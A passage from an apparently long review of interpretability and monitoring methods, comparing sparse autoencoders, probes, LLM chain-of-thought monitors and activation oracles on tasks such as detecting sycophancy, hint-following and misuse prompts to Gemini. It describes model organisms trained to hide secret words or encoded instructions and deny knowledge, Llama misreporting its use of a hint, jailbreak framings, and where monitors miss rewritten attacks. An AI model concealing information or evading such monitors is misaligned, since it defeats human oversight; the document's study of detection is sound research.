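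The method needs recorded clicks as labels, but no labelled examples of surprise. Many questions about AI models have this form. In another study, Movva and colleagues used SAEs to find features of chatbot responses that predicted which ones people preferred in training data. They found that people often preferred toxic responses and tended to reject those that emphasised environmental sustainability.

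Peng and colleagues take their other main example from work by Lindsey and colleagues, who used a close relative of the SAE to study how language models produce their answers. When a model had finished a line of verse ending in "grab it" but had not begun the next line, a feature for "rabbit" was already active. This suggested that the model was planning the rhyme in advance, and Lindsey and colleagues supported this interpretation by intervening on the model.

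The same researchers looked at how a model adds 36 and 59. They found one feature for sums whose last digit is 5 and another for adding numbers near 40 and 50, which together gave 95. Mueller and colleagues looked for a carried one, as in the method taught at school, and found at most faint signs of it in Gemma and Llama. They note that these models may have no such variable. The two groups studied different models, so Lindsey's finding does not explain why Mueller's search failed. But it shows how a supervised search can fail, even with good labels, if researchers are wrong about the method the model uses.

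An SAE can also be useful for discovery despite some errors that would ruin a detector. If a feature for surprise misses half of the surprising headlines, it makes a poor classifier, but it may still give researchers the idea of testing surprise. They can then label the headlines directly, without the SAE. A false lead wastes some of their time. Direct labelling does not help with concepts missing from the SAE's dictionary, because nothing prompts researchers to check them. The loss of information that Peng and colleagues use to explain the SAE's weakness in detection can therefore affect discovery too.

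Researchers can sometimes make discoveries with an ordinary classifier too. One of Kantamneni and colleagues' tasks was to tell ChatGPT's writing from people's. An SAE feature that responded mainly to punctuation had a suspiciously high AUC of 0.82. When the researchers looked at the data, they found that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts more often ended in a space, a flaw nobody had set out to look for. They then ran their logistic regression classifier on 2.8 million tokens of other text and saw that it responded most strongly to punctuation, so they could have found the same flaw without an SAE.

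In this case the researchers already knew they wanted to separate ChatGPT's writing from people's, but they didn't know which cue distinguished the two. A classifier trained for a known question can be used to find the cues it relies on, but it combines them all into one score. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that an SAE can in theory separate several independent cues, and that tools for describing its features already exist. Neither the headline study nor the punctuation example tests how well an SAE would help an auditor who has no outcome to predict.

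## How specialised classifiers hold up on new data

People train a probe on existing examples and then apply it to new text, which may cover other topics, be much longer, or come from users trying to avoid detection. Specialised classifiers usually beat SAEs when the training and test data were similar. Ivanova and colleagues also tested the classifiers on data that differed from the training data and compared them with a general LLM monitor.

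The individual task results below come from their March 2026 post. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the later version for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, adds human reviewers, monitors with optimised prompts, and an LLM agent with interpretability tools.

### What the nine tasks ask

In most of the tasks, a method receives all or part of a chain of thought and answers a question about the model that wrote it. The model is Qwen3-32B in every task except self-deletion, which uses Gemma 3 27B.

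| Question | Usual data | New data | Result on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the model stop reasoning soon? | Maths and logic puzzles | Training on other subjects, same test puzzles | Probes far ahead of monitors |
| Will Gemma delete itself in its next reply? | Maths and logic puzzles | Training on other subjects, same test puzzles | Linear and SAE probes ahead on g-mean², but not on AUC |
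| Will this reasoning raise or lower the confidence the model reports? | Ethical dilemmas | Maths puzzles | All methods near chance or worse |
| Is the model being sycophantic? | Stories about quarrels | Sarcastic comments | Word-frequency classifier fell least |
| Did the model follow a professor's hint? | Multiple-choice questions | Physical common sense | Attention probe best |
| Is this answer unusual for the model? | Mostly moral dilemmas | Physical common sense | Most methods near chance |
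| Is this reasoning unusually long or short for the question? | Maths puzzles | Chemistry | Monitors did well, and the attention probe matched them |
| How undecided is the model at this point? | Science questions | Medicine, logic, reading and a blackmail scenario | Every method failed |
| Which sentences should a summary of the reasoning keep? | Mixed questions | No separate test | No method did well |

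The last task used no trained classifiers. The researchers deleted early sentences from the reasoning and measured how much the model's output changed. Even when methods removed only one or two sentences, their results differed about as much as the results of removing almost everything and removing nothing.

Two of the specialised methods are new here. The word-frequency classifier, known as TF-IDF, counts the words in the chain of thought, gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts, and applies logistic regression. It never sees the activations. The attention probe uses the activations at every token and learns how much each token should count. In its simplest form,

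$$\text{score} = \sum_j a_j\,(v \cdot x_j), \qquad a_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot x_j}}{\sum_i e^{q \cdot x_i}}$$

where $x_j$ is the list of activations at token $j$, and training sets the weights $v$ and $q$. The shares $a_j$ add up to 1, so the score is a weighted average over the whole text.

### Labels from repeated runs

A language model's output is partly random, so one run is poor evidence of what the model tends to do. If Qwen has an even chance of stopping soon after a certain sentence, no method could predict a label taken from one run better than chance.

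For the first task, Ivanova and colleagues ran Qwen 50 times from each point in the test. They labelled a point "yes" if the reasoning ended 20 to 60 tokens later in at least 45 runs, and "no" if it continued for more than 200 tokens in at least 45 runs. If the reasoning had an even chance of ending 20 to 60 tokens after a point, that point would be labelled "yes" only about twice in a billion sets of 50 runs.

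The researchers discarded every point that met neither condition. This makes the labels reliable but removes the uncertain cases that occur in practice, so the scores may be too high.

Fifty runs for each of the 46,160 training examples would have taken a lot of compute, so the researchers used a single finished run instead and measured how far each point was from the run's end.

The researchers then removed shortcuts from the test. Longer chains of thought are more likely to be near their end, so a classifier could do well by measuring length alone. The researchers grouped the test cases by length into 500-token bands and kept equal numbers of positive and negative cases in each. They also kept these numbers within one of each other for every puzzle, so recognising the puzzle would not help. A probe could still learn the length rule from the training data, but would gain little from it in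 the test.

Other tasks needed different controls. One tested whether a method can tell when reasoning is long for its question. A thousand words might be long for an easy puzzle but short for a hard one, so the researchers paired examples that had similar word counts but were long or short relative to their questions.

In the hint task, the prompt includes a hint that a Stanford professor thinks a certain answer is correct, and the goal is to determine whether Qwen followed the professor or reached the answer independently. In an earlier version, the professor could be wrong, and monitors had an AUC above 0.96, largely because GPT-5.2 could check whether Qwen's answer was correct. The researchers changed the hint to always give the right answer.

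### Predicting what a model will do next

On the first task, every type of probe had an AUC above 0.90 after training on other subjects. The monitors did worse than chance. Without examples, the yes-or-no monitor predicted that Qwen was about to stop in 97% of cases, although it was in only half. The monitor could therefore correctly identify at most 6% of the negative cases, so its g-mean² could not exceed 0.06. With examples, it predicted a stop every time and scored zero.

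The test cases help explain this. Each ends just before Qwen states a final answer, where a reader would expect the reasoning to finish. But Qwen often states an answer and then checks it again. In one example it checked a sum 13 times without changing its answer. The probes were trained on thousands of examples of when Qwen really stops, while the monitors were given a handful at most.

The word-frequency classifier, which uses only the text, also beat the monitors by a wide margin, so at least part of the signal must be in the text. The monitors' failure therefore doesn't show that the answer is available only from the activations.

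The test has 58 cases. If half are positive, an AUC of 0.90 has a standard error of about 0.04 by the usual formula. That is too large to rank the probes against one another, but far too small to explain their lead over the monitors, whose AUC was 0.60 to 0.62 on the usual data.

SAE probes and the word-frequency classifier did better on the maths test after training on chemistry, ethical dilemmas, reading comprehension and general reasoning than after training on maths. Both training sets had 46,160 examples, but the maths examples came from only 36 prompts. Ivanova and colleagues think the greater variety of the other set explains the result.

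The results were very different on the task about reported confidence. Qwen answers a question, then rates its confidence from 1 to 10. The method is given only the chain of thought and has to predict whether it raises or lowers the rating. One example question is whether a student who played video games all night should tell the teacher the truth. Qwen recommended confessing after each of two chains of thought, but its average confidence was 9.67 after one and 6.87 after the other.

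To make the labels, the researchers collected 100 ratings for each question and took the five chains of thought with the most extreme ratings. They inserted each chain into 15 new conversations and kept it if the new ratings clearly differed from the original 100.

No method had a g-mean² above 0.48, even on the usual ethical dilemmas. Probes and the word-frequency classifier scored highest on the dilemmas, but their scores fell almost to zero on maths puzzles, where they were among the worst methods. The monitors scored lower on the dilemmas, but their scores fell less on the puzzles.

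The training set had only 286 examples, all from ethical dilemmas, and the researchers suspect that more varied data would help. They also consider the task flawed because Qwen can see its earlier answer, but not its earlier reasoning, when it rates its confidence. A method therefore has to predict what answer the reasoning would produce and then how that answer would affect the rating.

### Telling whether a hint changed the answer

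On the usual questions in the hint task, monitors with and without examples both had a g-mean² of 0.77, compared with 0.66 for the linear probe and 0.60 for the attention probe. On new questions about physical common sense, such as how to remove marker pen from furniture, the monitor without examples fell to 0.46 and the word-frequency classifier fell from 0.65 to 0.40, while the attention probe rose to 0.67.

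A zero-shot monitor has no training examples to overfit, so its drop in performance on the new data suggests that the new questions were harder to judge. Part of the drop could come from the cut-off, if the figure is for the monitor that gives scores. A probe may also do worse on new data because the test is harder, and not necessarily because it learned a shortcut in training.

The attention probe's result is encouraging, but the 1,196 responses in the new test were to only 20 questions, so they provide much less evidence than responses to 1,196 separate questions would. The post also describes the usual questions as moral dilemmas in some places and as science and medical questions in others. This makes it hard to judge how different the new questions were from the training data.

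In detecting sycophancy, the linear probe scored 0.81 on the quarrel stories and the few-shot yes-or-no monitor scored 0.83. When the data changed to sarcastic comments, probes and monitors both fell to about chance. The word-frequency classifier's score fell the least, so some of the wording associated with sycophancy may carry over between subjects.

In both tasks, a response can count as sycophantic or as following the hint only if Qwen is easily swayed on that question. A classifier could therefore take a shortcut by learning to recognise when Qwen was unsure. Keeping the training and test questions separate stops it from succeeding by memorising questions, but doesn't remove this shortcut.

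They measured this uncertainty by interrupting the chain of thought after each sentence, adding "So, the answer is:", and recording the probability $p_i$ that Qwen gave to each possible answer. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

is zero when Qwen is certain and largest when all the answers are equally likely. A baseline that used only this entropy had an AUC of 0.83 on the sarcasm data, competitive with the best methods. Some of the apparent success at detecting sycophancy may therefore come from detecting doubt.

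A classifier that used entropy to decide whether an answer was unusual for Qwen scored about 0.25, which is chance. On the same task, the word-frequency classifier kept 98% of its score on new data, but its original score was only 0.246, also about chance.

### When the ranking survives but the cut-off does not

The choice of cut-off caused some of the falls in g-mean². In the self-deletion task, the user keeps telling Gemma that its answer is wrong, and the prompt offers it a command for deleting itself if it becomes frustrated. Linear and SAE probes had much higher g-mean² than the monitors. But AUC was similar for the probes and the monitors that gave scores, so both ranked the conversations about equally well. Ivanova and colleagues attribute the difference in g-mean² to poor cut-offs. They had only 32 or 52 validation examples for choosing the cut-offs, depending on the training data.

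A better cut-off can rescue a method only if its ranking is good. Suppose the scores for positive and negative cases each follow a bell curve of the same width. The highest g-mean² that any cut-off could then achieve is

$$\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\right]^2$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. This gives 0.67 for an AUC of 0.9, 0.52 for 0.8 and 0.33 for 0.6.

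In the confidence task, the attention probe had an AUC of 0.6 on maths puzzles but a g-mean² near zero. The researchers concluded that it had picked up some signal but that its cut-off was badly placed. Even the ideal cut-off would have raised its g-mean² only to about 0.33, slightly above chance. With 88 test cases, an AUC of 0.6 is less than two standard errors from 0.5, so the probe may have picked up no signal.

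The sycophancy scores have more room for improvement, since AUC held up better than g-mean² on the sarcasm data. Comparing tasks by g-mean² alone can be misleading, because methods had higher g-mean² on the hint task than on sycophancy but considerably lower AUC.

Predicting entropy itself involves a similar problem of scale. Here the method has to give a number, and Ivanova and colleagues score it with

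$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{mean squared error}}{\text{variance of the true values}}$$

A perfect method scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. On the usual science questions, the attention probe reached 0.42 and the zero-shot monitor 0.25. On new data, every method did worse than always predicting that data's average, with median scores across four datasets of −0.88 for the attention probe, −1.64 for the zero-shot monitor and −2.28 for the few-shot monitor.

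The researchers think the methods may still detect how undecided Qwen is but place it on the wrong scale. Average entropy was 0.45 on the logic questions and only 0.03 on the reading questions. Suppose the true values for two points are 0 and 0.06, and a method predicts 0.20 and 0.26. The order and the difference are exactly right, but $R^2$ is about −43. A rank correlation, which ignores the scale, would show whether this happened.

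An analyst who knew what share of the new cases were positive could set a cut-off without labels. For example, if half the cases in a test were positive, the analyst could flag the half with the highest scores. In real use, people seldom know the share, and when misbehaviour is rare, even a small error in estimating that share can produce many false alarms.

### No method leads everywhere

In the March post, the best non-LLM method beat the best monitor on six of the nine tasks. On average across the seven main yes-or-no tasks, every specialised method did better than every monitor on new data. Ivanova and colleagues warn that seven tasks are too few to put much weight on the averages.

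The specialised methods had their largest leads on stopping and self-deletion, the two tasks in which the researchers changed the training data and kept the test the same. They chose this design because test examples take more resources to make, but say they would not use it again and plan to rerun the experiments with separate tests. The new training data for both tasks covered several subjects, whereas the training data for most of the other tasks had one main kind of question. The two large leads are therefore good evidence that a classifier with varied training can handle an unfamiliar subject, but little evidence of how one trained on a single subject would perform.

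The specialised methods had far more labelled data than the LLM monitors, and the researchers do not claim that probes are better than LLMs for monitoring reasoning. The monitors all used GPT-5.2, and a stronger model or a better prompt might have done better. Each task covers only one subject model, so the results may not carry over to other models. The researchers also favoured tasks on which monitors struggle.

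The workshop paper, *When “Just Read the Chain of Thought” Fails*, concluded that specialised methods could do well while general ones struggled to generalise. The ICML version reports more even results, with specialised classifiers, monitors and the LLM agent each doing best on some tasks. Monitors with optimised prompts still often did no better than chance, so the prompts were probably not the main problem. Human reviewers also often did no better than chance.

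*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* also reports results for an ensemble of all the methods, which the researchers selected using in-distribution results and then scored on new data. It beat the human reviewers on six of seven tasks. The reviewers were a weak baseline, but the result suggests that different methods pick up different information.

### Probes for monitoring Gemini's users

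The nine tasks are mostly artificial, partly because monitors already do well on realistic ones. Google has used probes in practice to detect users who ask its Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind these probes. Engels and Neel Nanda worked on both this research and the nine tasks.

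Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short prompts. The long prompts in the test placed a request among whole repositories of code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They set the cut-offs on separate validation data, which contained no long prompts. For comparison, they instructed three Gemini models to classify the prompts.

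| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, using the highest token score | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, using the highest average over 10 tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
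| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with an instruction | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with an instruction | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging over tokens fails on long prompts because harmless text dilutes the attack. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens, and the attention probe gives each of them 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. The attack gets 95% of the total weight in a prompt of 5,000 tokens, but only 10% in a prompt of 900,000.

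Taking the highest score avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely. If one harmless token in a million scored above the cut-off, independently of the others, a 1,000-token prompt would cause a false alarm about 0.1% of the time, and a 900,000-token prompt 59% of the time. As a compromise, Kramár and colleagues average the scores over 10 tokens at a time and take the highest average. This reduces the influence of a single stray token, and an attack can still fill a whole 10-token window.

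A lower cut-off for long prompts might also have helped the original attention probe, since it flagged no harmless long prompts, but the error rates alone can't show by how much. The linear probe may look worse than it should because the researchers had tuned their training set-up for larger probes. On other datasets, the linear probe's median AUC was 0.81, compared with 0.94 for Kantamneni and colleagues' logistic regression.

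Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the memory of Google's chips. The new design achieved a similar result with short training prompts. Specialists who can foresee a change in the data may therefore be able to design for it without collecting many new examples.

Other changes were harder to handle. The probe with 10-token averages, which the researchers selected for further tests, missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation, compared with 14% for Flash. When another model rewrote attacks as stories, the probe missed 42% and Flash 21%. The probe did better than Flash on attacks that used known tricks for getting round safeguards, missing 2% compared with 9%. General methods can also fail when the data change, as Flash Lite did on long prompts.

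Kramár and colleagues combined these results into one weighted error rate. They counted false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because almost all real users are harmless. Flash's error rate was 2.04% and the selected probe's was 2.64%, with wide margins of uncertainty. But the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because Gemini has already computed the activations to answer the user.

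Combining the probe with the LLM, Flash, gave a lower error than using either alone. The probe decided the cases where its score was very high or very low and passed the rest, about 8% of prompts, to Flash. Kramár and colleagues also report that a combination of the two beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. If every prompt cost the same, sending 8% to Flash would cost about one-twelfth as much as sending them all, so the two figures may describe different settings, or the prompts passed to Flash may have been cheaper than average.

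The uncertainty ranges for most of these combinations overlap, so the accuracy gain is less certain than the cost saving. The study also covers only one kind of misuse, and only in what users write, not in Gemini's replies.

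## Language models trained to explain activations, compared with specialised tools

Activation oracles are meant to combine a probe's access to activations with an LLM monitor's ability to take any question. They have compared well with tools that researchers tuned for particular auditing tasks, but have done badly on several tests where the surrounding text contains no clues to the answer.

### From activations to an answer

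Karvonen and colleagues work with two models. The target model is the one under study. The oracle starts as a copy of it, and further training (fine-tuning) teaches the copy to read the target's activations. An analyst then takes four steps:

1. Run the target model on a prompt and save its activations from one layer, usually halfway through the network. The analyst can keep the activations for a single token or for many.
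2. Write a prompt for the oracle. It gives the layer number, then one placeholder token for each saved list of activations, then the question.
3. Run the oracle on this prompt and, after its second layer, add the saved activations at the placeholders.
4. Let the oracle write its answer.

The formula for the third step is

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i \rVert \, \frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert}$$

where $h_i$ is the oracle's own list of activations at placeholder $i$, $v_i$ is the saved list from the target, and $\lVert \cdot \rVert$ is the length of a list treated as a vector. The formula rescales $v_i$ to the length of $h_i$ before adding it. If $h_i$ has length 50 and $v_i$ has length 200, $v_i$ shrinks to a quarter of its size. It keeps its direction, so the oracle can accept activations from different layers, or the difference between two models' activations, without separate calibration. When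 Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing the placeholder's activations instead, the activations at those positions grew up to 100,000-fold during training.

The million training examples are of three kinds:

| Source | Examples | What the oracle has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations from *LatentQA*, in which the target follows an instruction such as talking like a pirate | 64,000 | Answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" |
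| Seven existing classification datasets | 336,000 | Answer yes-or-no questions such as "Is this statement true?" |
| Web pages and chat logs | 600,000 | Predict the tokens just before or after the activations |

The last kind needs no labels. Training took about 10 hours on one high-end chip for a model with 8 billion parameters and 90 chip-hours for one with 70 billion.

### Four auditing tasks

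Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known hidden behaviour. The oracles had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model. There were four tasks:

- Find a secret word. Each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 gives hints about a word but never states it.
- Find the user's gender. The model answers as if it knows the gender but denies knowing it.
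- Find a hidden instruction. A Llama model obeys an instruction written in an encoded form and never reveals it.
- Find out what fine-tuning changed. Six models had learned to give risky financial advice, encourage dangerous sports or give bad medical advice, mixed in with ordinary chat.

On the first three tasks, the oracle was compared with methods from Cywiński and colleagues, who had tuned a procedure of up to four steps for each task. Their white-box methods used the model's internals, while their black-box methods only prompted the model and read its output. Using a single question, the oracle found the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best white-box method, and the hidden instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. It also beat the best white-box method on the gender task.

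Simple prompting was harder for the oracle to beat. The best black-box method made the model continue the user's message from an opening such as "The secret is…". The oracle matched or beat this method on two of the three tasks and did worse on the third. In a small informal trial on spotting false details in a film description, asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well as the oracle, and the researchers did not pursue the idea.

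On the fourth task, the oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's, and an LLM agent used the oracle's descriptions to work out what had changed. The competing white-box method needed tuning over about 100 runs. Both methods averaged 2 out of 5, slightly above the black-box agents. A score of 2 meant naming the topic, such as finance, and higher scores required noticing that something was wrong with the model. Five of the six models behaved almost normally outside their topic, so 2 may have been close to the highest achievable score, leaving little room to separate the methods. The claim that oracles match or beat the best baseline on three of the four tasks counts this tie.

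The oracles also needed some tuning. On the hidden instruction, GPT-4.1 extracted the relevant phrase from the oracle's wordy answers before grading. The choice of tokens mattered even more. An oracle trained only on the *LatentQA* conversations found the secret word 4.4% of the time when it read the whole prompt, but 21.6% of the time when it read only the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Changing the input helped this oracle about as much as the extra training data had helped the full one, but an auditor who does not know the secret cannot check which tokens work best.

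The extra data did help more generally. In ten of 12 combinations of model and test, training on all three kinds of data gave the best result. To find out whether this came from variety or quantity, Karvonen and colleagues trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each, one with all three kinds of data and the other without examples of predicting nearby text. The oracle trained on more varied data did better on most tests, and training on the full million examples helped further. Varied training also made the results less sensitive to the learning rate. With only the *LatentQA* conversations, using the second-best learning rate instead of the best reduced accuracy on gender from 91% to 65%.

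### Text inversion

Suppose a model working on a puzzle writes something about modular arithmetic, then stops to reconsider. An analyst gives the oracle the activations from that point and asks what the model is uncertain about. The oracle answers "modular arithmetic". It may have detected the model's doubt, or it may have reconstructed the nearby words from the activations and guessed from those, which is called text inversion. An analyst who has the text could read those words without the oracle. Text inversion is a particular worry for activation oracles because 60% of their training examples ask them to reconstruct nearby text.

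A model's weights and the text it has read completely determine its activations. An oracle can still be useful if the weights contain something that the text does not, such as a secret word learned in fine-tuning, or if the model has already worked out something that a reader would find hard to work out.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the first possibility by fine-tuning models on invented biographies of 100 people. They then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, oracles were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for an untrained copy of the model. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the oracle was right 35% of the time. The prompts contained none of these facts, so the oracles must have got some information from the activations. The low scores may partly reflect gaps in what the fine-tuned models had learned.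 When asked directly, those models got over 80% of open-ended questions right but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) focused on the second possibility in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*. They applied the released oracles to ordinary Qwen3 models and designed tests in which nearby text would not reveal the answer.

In the simplest test, Qwen had to answer an arithmetic problem without writing any reasoning, and the oracle had to predict Qwen's answer. The oracle kept naming 10 and 12, even when the answer was −8,369 or 138. The right number could still have ranked high among the oracle's possible answers, but the researchers did not check this.

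Another test used pairs of puzzles, one complete and one with a necessary fact missing. The researchers inserted each of 54 neutral fragments of reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", into Qwen's reasoning about both versions. An oracle that could detect confusion should have answered differently for the two. The oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never identified the missing fact.

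The researchers also tested the oracle at 2,300 points where Qwen was about to change course in its reasoning. The oracle gave a specific and correct reason about 10% of the time. After they removed the cases that an LLM could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained. In 15 further cases, they changed an earlier part of the reasoning so that Qwen would reconsider for a different reason, but kept the tokens given to the oracle the same. The oracle updated its answer correctly in eight of these cases, but all eight answers repeated a word from just before those tokens, so the test could not rule out text inversion.

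Many of the oracle's other answers were too vague to be useful. In a sample of 77 answers, an LLM judge rated 49.4% as vague or generic. For example, "The model is uncertain about its calculations" is true of almost any hard maths problem. More specific answers were sometimes made up. When Qwen was solving a problem about arranging plates in a circle, the oracle's answer was that Qwen was considering the letters of "BANANA". For a problem about counting ice cubes in a frying pan, the oracle's answers were about fish in a pond and eggs laid by hens.

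A correct answer may also come from information already in the oracle. Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle whether Qwen was withholding information about subjects politically sensitive in China. The oracle detected censorship in five of nine cases with Qwen's activations and in seven of nine without them. It was built from Qwen, so it already contained the facts, and its training seems to have made it more likely to discuss them.

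The oracles did pick up one kind of signal that a text reader missed. When the researchers steered a model very slightly towards talking like a pirate, its reply looked normal, but the oracle mentioned the sea and a desire for adventure. Fine-tuning may add a similar constant bias to a model's activations, which would help explain why oracles do better on model organisms than on ordinary reasoning.

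### Improving the tests and the training

Some of the poor results may have come from how researchers scored the oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUC of 0.83 on a test of detecting sycophancy from a chain of thought. Oracles built from Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything, but they still give "Yes" a higher probability when the response is sycophantic. The oracle ranked responses much better than it classified them, as did the probes whose cut-offs failed on new data.

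Bauer and colleagues say this largely explains the near-chance results that Jakkli and colleagues reported on sycophancy. But those results were already AUCs, of about 0.55 and 0.60. The explanation could still be right if Jakkli and colleagues calculated the AUC from yes-or-no answers, because in that case

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\text{TPR} + \text{TNR}}{2}$$

which is 0.5 for an oracle that always says no. Their test was also small, with 10 sycophantic and 10 ordinary responses. If the AUC of 0.60 comes from those 20, its standard error is about 0.13, which is too large to tell a weak signal from none. A probe had an AUC of 0.77 on the same activations, but the researchers measured this on the probe's own training data. The test therefore says little about whether an oracle or a probe is better at detecting sycophancy.

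Giving the oracle too few tokens can also make it look worse. When Bauer and colleagues asked why a model was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last token and 2.10 when given the last 50. The 2.10 was higher than the score of a Qwen model that read the full text.

To measure progress, Bauer and colleagues built AObench, which has 11 tests, including guessing secret words, predicting numbers and recognising when information is missing. One test gives the oracle the same tokens from different contexts and checks whether its answers change. After adjustment for chance, the original training method scored 0.244.

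The most effective improvement was to replace the *LatentQA* conversations with questions about chains of thought. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a chain of thought in two and wrote questions about the second part that would be hard to answer from the text of the first part but might be answerable from the activations. This change alone raised the score to 0.310. The researchers also gave the oracle five adjacent layers at once, trained it on text the target model had written, and doubled the strength of the injected activations. Together, the changes raised the score to 0.435. The new training data and several of the tests consist of reasoning by the target model, so the oracle might improve less on other material.

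The new conversations made the answers more specific, which at first gave the oracle more chances to be wrong. With the other changes, the score for avoiding invention rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. Bauer and colleagues say that the improved oracles still hallucinate frequently, but that an analyst can reduce the problem by asking the same question several times. On the secret-word task, a single answer was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers asked ten times and accepted an answer only if at least eight samples agreed, they got an answer in 19.4% of cases, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. For 100 secret words, that means about 18 right answers, one wrong answer and 81 words left unanswered, instead of 47 right and 53 wrong.

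This filter needs no labels, so it would work in a real audit. But it catches only errors that vary from one attempt to the next, so an oracle that answers 10 to every sum could easily pass it.

Bauer and colleagues also trained oracles on the labelled examples from Ivanova and colleagues' reasoning tasks. These oracles fairly consistently matched a linear probe but never significantly outperformed it. An analyst who already has the labels would therefore do better to train the probe, which takes much less compute to run. Attention probes beat linear ones on some of these tasks, so the activations can contain more information than a linear probe extracts.

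The researchers also trained a model on the same questions, giving it the preceding text instead of the activations. It performed about as well as the oracle, but the researchers were too unsure of this early experiment to treat it as strong evidence. If the result held up, oracles would have no advantage as monitors when the text is available. Oracles could still help show what a particular activation contains, or help audit a model whose weights hold information that is not in the text.

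### When the starting model already has the behaviour

Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on an ordinary model and then used it to audit fine-tuned versions of that model. An auditor may not have an earlier version without the hidden behaviour, especially if the behaviour emerged gradually during training.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues trained oracles on models that already had an unusual preference, either for Italian food or for military submarines. Each oracle was worse than an ordinary oracle at detecting, in related models, the preference of the model it was trained on, but it could still detect the other preference. They found a similar problem with models that kept secret words.

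They suggest a simple explanation. Suppose a model's activations on a prompt $p$ are

$$x(p) = \mu + \delta(p)$$

where $\mu$ is the same for every prompt and $\delta(p)$ depends on the prompt. The correct answers in the oracle's training data depend only on $\delta(p)$, so the oracle learns to ignore $\mu$. If the model is always slightly inclined towards Italian food, this inclination becomes part of what the oracle ignores.

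The researchers offer this as an intuition. Their tests are a worst case because their models show the behaviour fully, whereas a real behaviour might be only partly present when the oracle is trained. But oracles are efficient mainly because an auditor can reuse one on many versions of a model, and if the first version has the behaviour, the oracle could miss it in all of them.

### Predictive concept decoders

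An oracle gives an answer without showing what it based the answer on. Huang and colleagues addressed this by making the decoder in their predictive concept decoder work from a short list of concepts. For each token, the encoder calculates

$$x' = W_{\text{emb}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where TopK keeps the 16 highest of 32,768 concept scores and sets the rest to zero, and $W_{\text{emb}}$ turns the result back into a list the decoder can read. This is almost the same calculation as in an SAE, but the training goal is different. The target model reads 32 tokens of web text, the encoder compresses its activations for the last 16, and the decoder has to predict the 16 tokens that follow. The encoder never sees a question, so it cannot tailor the list to one.

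In the first test, Huang and colleagues used three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts that trick a model into giving help it would normally refuse. They tried each kind on a Llama model with 50 harmful requests and asked what the assistant was thinking about. When the prompt framed the request as part of a dream, the decoder mentioned the harmful action 50% of the time. Every other method, including asking Llama itself, scored below 30%. On another kind of jailbreak, the decoder's score more than tripled when it received the activations directly instead of the short list of concepts, which seemed to leave out important information.

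In the second test, Llama had to name a large prime, such as the 9,950th, and the prompt gave it the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards, Llama usually claimed to have used a clever method. The decoders were much more likely than Llama to reveal the hint. However, the activations they read came from the user's message, which contained the hint, so they could have succeeded by text inversion. An LLM monitor reading the prompt would also have seen the hint.

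Text inversion cannot explain the third result, because the input text gave no hint of the answer. The researchers gave Llama the message "Hi." and altered its activations to represent one of 58 concepts, such as oceans. The decoder named something directly relevant to the concept more often than either Llama or a decoder trained by the *LatentQA* method.

An SAE trained on the same data was better at listing concepts relevant to the altered activations, which made it more useful for a person to read. But when Huang and colleagues used it as the encoder, the decoder performed poorly on questions about the user.

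The list of concepts lets an analyst check surprising answers. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's explanations cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 refusals, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. The same description also mentioned full stops and future events, so it only weakly supports the decoder's explanations. Llama's mistaken claim that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 is a better example. In about 30% of such cases, the decoder's explanation was that Llama was considering times and dates, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90%. Earlier researchers had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrected the mistake.

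People's ability to interpret the concepts levelled off at around 100 million training tokens. Supporters of the argument from scale would need a training objective whose results keep improving beyond that point.

### Descriptions without a question

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked anything specific. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two language models. The verbaliser $V$ reads an activation $x$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training makes this error small:

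$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(x)} \lVert x - R(z) \rVert_2^2$$

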